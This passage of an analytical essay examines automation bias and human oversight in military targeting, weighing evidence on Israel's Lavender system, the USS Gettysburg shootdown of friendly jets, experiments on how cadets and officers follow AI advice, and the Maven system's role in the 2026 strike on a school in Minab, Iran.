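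Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite Dwoskin's article to support their view that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The article corrects the impression that every review took seconds, but it also repeats the claim that reviewers checked only that the target was male, so "likely incorrect" is too strong. The article doesn't confirm that claim fully independently, since both outlets used unnamed sources and may have spoken to some of the same people. Most likely, the reviews varied between units and weeks, and the shortest ones concerned junior suspects early in the war.

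The table shows how far a staff shortage could explain short reviews. According to Dwoskin, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. The table assumes that 100 were on duty at any time and did nothing but check Lavender's 37,000 names.

| Time per person | Total work (hours) | Time needed by 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 19 hours |
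| 1 hour | 37,000 | 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 days |

The soldiers also had to vet the buildings Gospel listed, so all these times are underestimates. Still, an hour per person was feasible for an army willing to wait several weeks or assign more analysts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) argues that with enough analysts, the two systems could have been a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended limiting the vetting, saying that junior militants were not worth the manpower.

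### Wrong names, permitted deaths and rushed checks

The death toll depended on how many civilian deaths the army would accept in a strike, as well as on Lavender's accuracy. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. For some senior commanders, it accepted more than 100. The IDF denies approving such numbers for whole categories of target and says it assesses each strike individually.

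Suppose an army bombs 100 homes from a list that is 90% accurate, and each strike kills three people besides the man on the list. The strikes kill ten men wrongly identified as militants and 300 other people. If the list were perfect, no man would be wrongly identified, but 100 strikes would still kill 300 other people. To prevent those deaths, the army would have to change its rules, for example by no longer allowing strikes on men at home with their families. If it struck the men on the original list only when it expected no bystanders to die, it would still kill the ten who were wrongly identified.

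Rushed checks can cause deaths even when the target is correctly identified and the limit on civilian deaths is strict. +972 Magazine reports that bombs sometimes hit a house after the target had left, because nobody had verified in real time that he was there.

Estimates of how many civilians are in a building can also be wrong. A soldier told Dwoskin that his unit used software to make such estimates for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software estimated how many people were still in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, a building got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. The count missed people whose phones were dead and children who had no phones. If half the people still in a district were children without phones, a reading of 25% would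 mean that half the residents were still there.

### Automation bias or orders

Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) presents the +972 account as a possible case of people relying too much on AI. But David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning.

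If +972 Magazine's sources are accurate, Omand's explanation fits the junior suspects better. The officers knew about one name in ten was wrong. They also said the army had told them to treat Lavender's output as an order, with no requirement to look at the intelligence behind it. B. did not think his 20 seconds added anything. An officer in that position has not misjudged the machine, so teaching him about automation bias would make little difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin similarly distinguish operators' own errors from procedures that instruct them to follow a recommendation uncritically.

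Over-trust may still have shaped the policy. B. recalled that officers checked more carefully at first and stopped once the system kept being right, much like the volunteers who stopped watching a reliable engine monitor in the 1993 experiments. Commanders may have made a similar mistake if they still assumed 90% accuracy after lowering the threshold. They also lacked information needed to judge the outputs, because intelligence reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person.

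Fairly ordinary records could settle the matter. The orders in force on each date would show whether officers had to examine the underlying intelligence. Software logs could show how long they kept each file open, whether they looked at the raw material, and how many names they rejected. Investigators would also need records of how the threshold changed, the original accuracy sample and any daily quotas.

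If the orders required a full examination and officers had time for one, but the logs show approvals within seconds, automation bias would be the best explanation. If the orders waived the examination, the cause was policy. If the orders required it but quotas made it impossible, commanders had overloaded the officers. Omand noted in 2024 that Israel's military had not given outsiders independent access to its system. On the published evidence, a policy of accepting errors is the most likely explanation for the shortest reviews.

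### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. No policy required the crew to accept errors, but they mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two aviators had ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

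The fear of cruise missiles was reasonable. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and that evening the Truman's aircraft had bombed Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The carrier's group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and received reports of more drones, according to a U.S. official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

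Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. His ship was responsible for the group's air defence but had not taken part in planning the strikes. Many on its watch team did not understand the timetable or how the aircraft would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

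Several sources of information failed or weakened on the same night. The details come from press accounts of the Navy's investigation, the fullest of which is The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Source of information | What it normally provides | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Replies from friendly aircraft | Malfunctioning, without the sailors on watch knowing |
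| Link 16, a data network | Positions shared between ships and aircraft | Unreliable for weeks, and down from about 6 p.m. to 9 p.m. |
| The cruiser's own radar | Tracks of nearby objects | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| An E-2D radar aircraft | A view from above | Radar problems |
| The ship's combat information centre | People to compare all of these | Changing shifts as the jets came back |

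The two jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown". Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, so an unknown object flying towards the carrier looked like an enemy.

The sailors needed to know about the IFF fault because it made the missing reply weaker evidence that the contact was a missile. As a hypothetical example, suppose a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and missiles never reply. If a working IFF system misses one friendly aircraft in 100, a contact with no reply is a missile about 99% of the time. If a faulty system misses half of them, the figure falls to 67%. The investigation attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

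The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, but this is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction described in the same article. A Navy official told reporters that the same IFF software problem affected other ships too. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

The investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on people. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The sailors did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should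 have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

If those findings are right, both machine error and the crew's deference to the system contributed to the shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew trusted the system to mark friendly aircraft as friendly, and took the missing mark as evidence that the aircraft was not friendly. As far as the public accounts show, they did not follow a false "missile" label from Aegis. The case therefore does not fit neatly into either standard type of automation bias.

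The Navy redacted much of the investigation, and the press accounts do not specify which data points the crew overlooked or how many seconds they had to notice them. After the first report of an engagement, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, even though someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The delay was probably not as bad as it sounds, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute and only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second shot. It mattered mainly for the third jet.

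The shootdown weakens the idea that Navy doctrine protects crews from over-trust. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's comparison of Aegis with Patriot had supported that idea. The Gettysburg had the safeguards the Navy relies on: a captain who decided whether to fire, a team of sailors around him, and a duty to challenge mistakes. Keeping the decision with people prevents a machine from firing on its own, but those people may still believe false information on their screens.

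The safeguards also depend on practice that this crew lacked. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. Sailors who rarely work with an air wing have less basis for questioning what the screen shows about its aircraft.

However, one accident is not enough to reject the doctrine. More than 30 Navy surface ships had taken part in the fighting in the region over about two years, and nobody has published how often a sailor spoke up and stopped a mistaken shot.

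## 2022 to 2026: experiments on target identification with AI advice

Unlike combat records, experiments let researchers count the wrong outputs that people catch as well as the ones they accept. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024) reports a 2022 survey that tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

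Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 seconds per image in the easier half and 7 seconds in the harder half, where one of the three features was completely hidden.

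After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch. In about one round in nine they received no advice, and their first answer stood. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others.

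Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This does not by itself show over-trust, because the public found the task very hard. On average they got 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 50%. If someone who is right 53% of the time believes that a well-tested AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they should expect the AI to be right in 78% of their disagreements, so switching is sensible. Half the advice was wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that.

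### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, based on quiz questions, use of AI products, programming experience and exposure to the subject. According to their model, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with moderate scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who has never used AI may be wary of it. Someone who has used a few applications may be confident about what AI can do without knowing where it fails, while an expert knows more about both.

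The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the sample contained few real experts. The published coefficients also give 16% only at a background score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86. At 0.86, the coefficients give a little under 20%, about the same as for people who knew nothing.

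The curve also describes switching after any AI advice, right or wrong, and more switching is worse only if people switch in the wrong cases. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to take its advice, and this willingness becomes over-trust when they can't tell good advice from bad.

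### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To test for over-trust, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

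Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. The paper also gives adjusted estimates of 8.3% and 18.2%, which are higher mostly because they use a different denominator.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
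| As a share of trials with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted estimate | 4.4 to 12.1% | 15.0 to 21.3% |

The first percentages apparently cover every easier round with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The design would produce about 524 easier rounds with advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, close to the totals in the table. The adjusted estimates, 8.3% and 18.2%, cover only rounds with wrong advice, so they are better measures of how often people follow a wrong output. They also account for sex, age, practice scores, and background and trust in AI, but these adjustments changed little.

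Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion is doubtful because they defined following advice as switching to match it. A cadet who was already right, received matching advice and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. They report selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals are about twice as large as that selection would allow.

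The cadets' results show how much this could matter. If half the advice was right, they received correct advice in about 258 trials and "rejected" it in 229 of them, or 89%. If they did as well here as in the practice rounds, where they got 77% right, the AI was confirming a correct answer in about 199 of the 258 trials. Subtracting those from the 229 leaves about 30 real rejections, out of 59 trials in which the cadet was wrong and the AI was right. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The true rate of aversion is therefore unknown, and the published 44% and the 3.9% don't measure comparable mistakes.

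### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI. The cadets scored higher than the civilians on every measure of AI background, and they were more enthusiastic about the technology's benefits and more worried about its dangers.

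The best evidence for this reading is that the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians switched at almost the same rate either way (11.7% against 11.4%). A good course on military AI would teach people to consider whether a system has been tested, but the same habit could lead them to over-trust it outside the tested conditions.

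Differences between the groups other than training could explain the result. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons why this shouldn't matter: recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training. The first reason is convincing about people's ability to do the task, but three years of using chatbots could still have changed how they treat a machine's advice. The third assumes that training matters most, which is what the comparison is supposed to show. Kahn and colleagues also accept that some of the cadets' greater AI background came from the spread of AI tools since 2022.

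The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, against 52% for the civilians. People who can see that the AI is wrong can reject its advice whatever their attitude towards AI. In the larger survey, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

The cadets' advantage remains after the statistical adjustment, which includes practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly. A cadet who is right 77% of the time will get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the difference in skill.

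AI background is a weak explanation too. It didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the model included the other factors. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the Dunning–Kruger curve, past the stage where people trust AI too much. But the fitted curve from the 2022 survey peaks at a background score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41. The two scores use slightly different weights, so the match may be a coincidence, but it isn't evidence that the cadets were well past the peak.

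Selection may also have affected the results. West Point chooses its students, 72% of the cadets were men compared with 43% of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. A fairer test of training would randomly assign cadets to take a course on AI errors either before or after the task.

The experiment measured only commission errors. Participants had no chance to notice an aircraft that the AI had missed, so the results don't cover omission errors, to which experienced pilots were more prone in Mosier's 1998 study. The whole survey also took a median of only 12 minutes, while in the 1993 experiments on engine monitoring, the people with the steadily reliable monitor fell behind only after about 20 minutes. Judging ten images without consequences can't reproduce the habits that someone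 forms by approving correct outputs for hours.

Despite these weaknesses, the result is reasonable evidence that over-trust varies between groups. The future officers followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The result is much weaker evidence that AI training caused the difference.

### Israeli, Australian and American officers

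Some newer experiments with military participants found no automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, according to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The summary doesn't give the size of either effect.

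Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have assumed automation bias in targeting without testing it, and that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. This correction is useful, but a preference for human sources doesn't rule out over-trust as defined here. If only half of the strikes proposed by each source were justified, officers who approved 70% of the human proposals and 60% of the software's would prefer the human sources and still approve too many of the software's targets.

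The result also bears on the dispute over Lavender. If Israeli personnel tend to doubt a machine's recommendation when they are free to decide, orders and quotas become a more likely explanation for reviews lasting 20 seconds. This inference is tentative because participants in an experiment are not under pressure from a commander to move on to the next target.

In a smaller Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (2024), Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

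The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The object the stranger was carrying did make a difference in most of the tests, so the trainees were evidently watching the person and ignoring the text. They had good reason to, because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong and the trainees could see the object for themselves. A Patriot operator looking at a symbol for an incoming missile cannot see the object it represents.

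The study was also too small to exclude a sizeable effect. For one set of clips, the estimate for correct labels is 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39. In a standard logit model, these figures are compatible with effects ranging from a 28% reduction in the odds of a right decision to more than a tripling of those odds.

In a third study, *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed serving senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The study measured their opinions about AI but not their decisions with it. Each officer rated their trust in AI across nine hypothetical wartime scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 when the AI was most precise and 0.59 when it was least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control.

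Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The officers' stated views were discriminating, but such views can be a poor guide to behaviour. Skitka's students, for example, underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed its wrong instructions.

### Countermeasures and their costs

**Deciding before seeing the advice** should make people look at the evidence for themselves. Every participant in the aircraft experiments decided first, so the error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians already reflect any benefit from doing so. The experiments can't show how much this helped, because no group saw the advice first.

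It took up to 10 seconds per image, a fifth of the 50 seconds the hypothetical Patriot crew had to check a label. For a list of buildings, it could take much longer, because reaching an independent view of each one would take as long as a full check. The software would then save time only in finding the targets.

Showing uncertainty takes almost no time. Describing the adviser as tested or untested was a crude way to do this, and it changed the switching rate by 3.9 percentage points among the cadets and 0.3 among the matched civilians. In the full 2022 survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 1.7 points more likely to switch when a "tested" AI gave the advice. These figures don't measure whether people made fewer mistakes, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A live confidence score for each target might be more useful, provided it falls when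 the system encounters something unfamiliar.

More detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources in the Israeli experiments. This is an improvement only if most of the extra approvals are for justified strikes. Details that help people recognise a good recommendation reduce harmful aversion to AI advice, but Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations can also strengthen misplaced trust.

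A general warning is also easy to give, but it may have led the Australian trainees to ignore correct labels as well as wrong ones. The study had no group without a warning, so its results cannot show whether the warning was why they ignored the labels.

**Inserting known errors** addresses a different problem, which is that reviewers checking a good system rarely find a mistake. None of these experiments tried it. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 targets a day, two of them wrong. Adding ten targets known to be wrong raises the share of errors from 1% to nearly 6%, for only 5% more work. It also measures the reviewer's performance. Someone who catches four of the ten planted errors is probably missing many of the real ones, and supervisors can learn this without waiting for a mistaken strike.

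The method needs test items to be kept reliably separate from real ones. If a planted target reached an aircrew, the result would be a much worse version of the 1979 accident with NORAD's test data.

An independent second check could in theory be very effective. If two cadets each followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would follow it only 0.7% of the time. Real pairs are unlikely to do so well, because they see the same misleading evidence and may defer to each other as well as to the machine. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second student to the crew made no difference. The second reviewer would at least need to decide without seeing the first one's answer, and preferably use a different source of information. This would take roughly twice the reviewing time or twice the staff.

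### Decisions per hour

None of these comparisons varied the number of decisions per hour. The aircraft task cut the time per image from 10 seconds to 7, but it also hid more of the aircraft in those rounds, so the effect of the shorter time can't be separated from the effect of the harder images. Everyone in that task saw ten images, the Australian trainees all had 12 clips of about the same length, and Lushenko's officers rated scenarios at their own pace. When the West Point results came out in May 2026, American forces had already used AI to speed up targeting in the war with Iran, so the number of decisions per hour was the variable that mattered most to them.

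The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong half the time. This gives researchers many errors to study from a short survey, but such advice is unlike that of a system that is right 95% of the time and that users have come to trust over weeks.

A more realistic test would take more of the participants' time, but it is feasible. To detect a rise in the rate of following wrong advice from 8% at a slow pace to 12% at a fast one, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, researchers would need about 880 wrong recommendations at each pace. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 17,600 decisions at each pace. If each person worked one four-hour shift, this would take about 37 people making 120 decisions an hour and 147 people making 30. The real numbers would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another. An army that could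 recruit 236 cadets for a 12-minute survey could probably still find enough participants.

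## 2026: high-volume targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Within 38 days they had struck more than 13,000, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by an Air Force officer. Much of the targeting used the Maven Smart System (Maven), which collects intelligence, proposes targets and helps users choose weapons for them.

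One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. American records still listed the school as a military site.

A strike every 86 seconds does not mean that reviewers had only 86 seconds per target. Planners had probably put many of the fixed sites on their lists years earlier, and American officials had chosen the date and size of the attack.

### From data feeds to a weapon

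Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI into military operations. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the Maven platform. The platform combines several kinds of software, only some of which use machine learning.

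| Step | What Maven does | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Puts video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map | Data integration |
| Retrieving known sites | Takes in candidate targets from existing military records | Database lookup |
| Finding new objects | Draws a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video | Image recognition |
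| Reading and summarising | Answers typed questions, summarises documents and looks for patterns among detections | Language model |
| Pairing a target with a weapon | Ranks the available options by time to strike, distance and fuel | Recommendation algorithm |
| Ordering and watching the strike | Passes the user's order on and shows the result | Fixed workflow |

In 2024, the version used by U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Analysts must still confirm or reject the labels from image recognition, and a user must select the target, pick the weapon and order the strike.

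Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites that it has already identified. Image recognition may find a moving truck in live video, and an analyst then checks the label. A building on an old list comes from the database lookup with its label already attached. That label works much like a fixed targeting rule, because a building recorded as a Revolutionary Guards facility is a candidate.

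The later steps do not check whether that label is correct. An aircraft 12 minutes away may rank above one 30 minutes away, but the ranking is the same whether the target is a barracks or a school.

Accounts of the language model's role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude does not directly create targets, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The narrower description is more likely to be accurate, because the figure of 1,000 matches the total for the whole first day and planners had compiled much of the target list without a language model.

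### Faster work and fewer people

Claims about Maven's speed vary widely, partly because they concern different tasks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Albergotti writes that the time needed to plan a strike fell from hours or days to minutes. CSIS says that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what the United States could have managed before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, said that language models had increased speed a further fivefold.

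In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven reportedly matched the performance of the team of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

It is less clear what happened to the checking. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 team, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 people analysing full-time. A team of 20 could do only a third as much, even if Maven did all the gathering. With 60 people, the team could have done as much analysis as before and still been 97% smaller.

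Cukor's percentages roughly described the past and did not refer to that team, so the calculation only illustrates how an army can use all the time it saves to cut staff and process more targets. If 20 people split 1,000 targets a day and spent their entire eight-hour shifts reviewing them, they would have less than ten minutes for each target, about half the time assumed in the earlier staffing example.

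CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the gains it cites are in speed and staffing, which don't measure how often the targets were correct. The claim may be true when the software saves people from copying data between eight or nine systems, as the Pentagon's chief AI officer said they used to do.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, because commanders may also have changed which targets they attacked or how often they attacked.

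Faster software is more clearly beneficial when a mistake does little harm. The Washington Institute's analysis quotes an Air Force general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who turns away from a nonexistent missile loses some time and fuel, whereas bombing a building on a false report cannot be undone.

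### The school in the database

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards base and had once been part of the same compound. A Washington Post analysis reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that gives a similar history. The walls between the school and the base were apparently complete by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.

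The United States nevertheless kept the site on record as a military facility. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, traces much of the failure to MIDB, the Defense Intelligence Agency's central target database, which the agency built in the 1980s and which still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Officials had ample warning that old records were a problem. Some target data was 10 or 20 years old during operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

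Old records become less reliable even if every entry was correct at first. Suppose that 0.5% of military sites turn into schools, clinics or other civilian buildings each year. After t years without an update, the share of wrong records is:

1 − 0.995ᵗ

This gives 3.4% after seven years and 9.5% after 20, or 34 and 95 wrong sites in a list of 1,000. The 0.5% rate is invented, and the true rate may be much lower. But the error grows with time since the last update, much as Patriot's timing error at Dhahran grew with time since the last restart. In both cases, operators saw no sign of the error on their displays.

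In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the people preparing the strike. The Decoder adds that analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Torpey credits Bloomberg with discovering the note, while The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times may well have carried the same reporting, so they should not count as two independent confirmations.

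A large attack can also draw on weaker records. Destroying Iran's navy was a priority of the war, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, according to the New York Times report. A list of 1,000 targets was more likely than a short one to include sites that analysts had neglected, so the average quality of the records could fall even if the software treated them all the same way. Lowering Lavender's threshold in Gaza carried a similar risk.

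### Missed checks and the number of dead

Several procedures could have caught the mistake. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An optional process called target vetting also checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process.

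According to Albergotti, people would normally review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images if they saw anything odd. Military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison at Minab.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site before the launch either. According to Torpey, the Pentagon's teams for this work had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

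At least two missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February. The published death tolls differ:

| Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Newsweek | 156, including 120 children |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | At least 157 |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| A separate UN communication in July | At least 168 |
| Iranian state media | 182: 168 children and 14 adults |

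The Newsweek figure comes from O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports both UN figures and notes that the UN did not present the higher one as final. The other counts come from Airwars (2026), which also lists at least 95 wounded; Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*; and KEYT, an American broadcaster that quoted Iranian state media. A total of about 157 has the best support because the UN mission and Airwars both arrived at it, though they may have used some of the same sources.

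The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. KEYT reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, the Associated Press reconstructed the strike and found that the military had almost immediately had evidence of what happened (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections to release the findings.

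### Bad intelligence and too much trust

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts failed to recognise changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong.

Bloomberg's September investigation attributed a larger role to AI. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told its reporters about three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on Maven. Planners had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected the system to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

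Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It added that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources mainly explain how the false record came about, while Bloomberg's also explain why nobody caught it. Analysts could have created the whole error before the record reached Maven, and Maven's users could still have trusted the resulting recommendation too much. Palantir's statement is compatible with both accounts, because software can work as its makers intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform.

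Albergotti's stronger claim, that AI would probably not have made this mistake, is harder to accept because Maven recommended the Minab site. Maven evidently did not compare new images of the site with old ones or search the web for the school's name before the strike. A different AI system that did either might well have caught the mistake.

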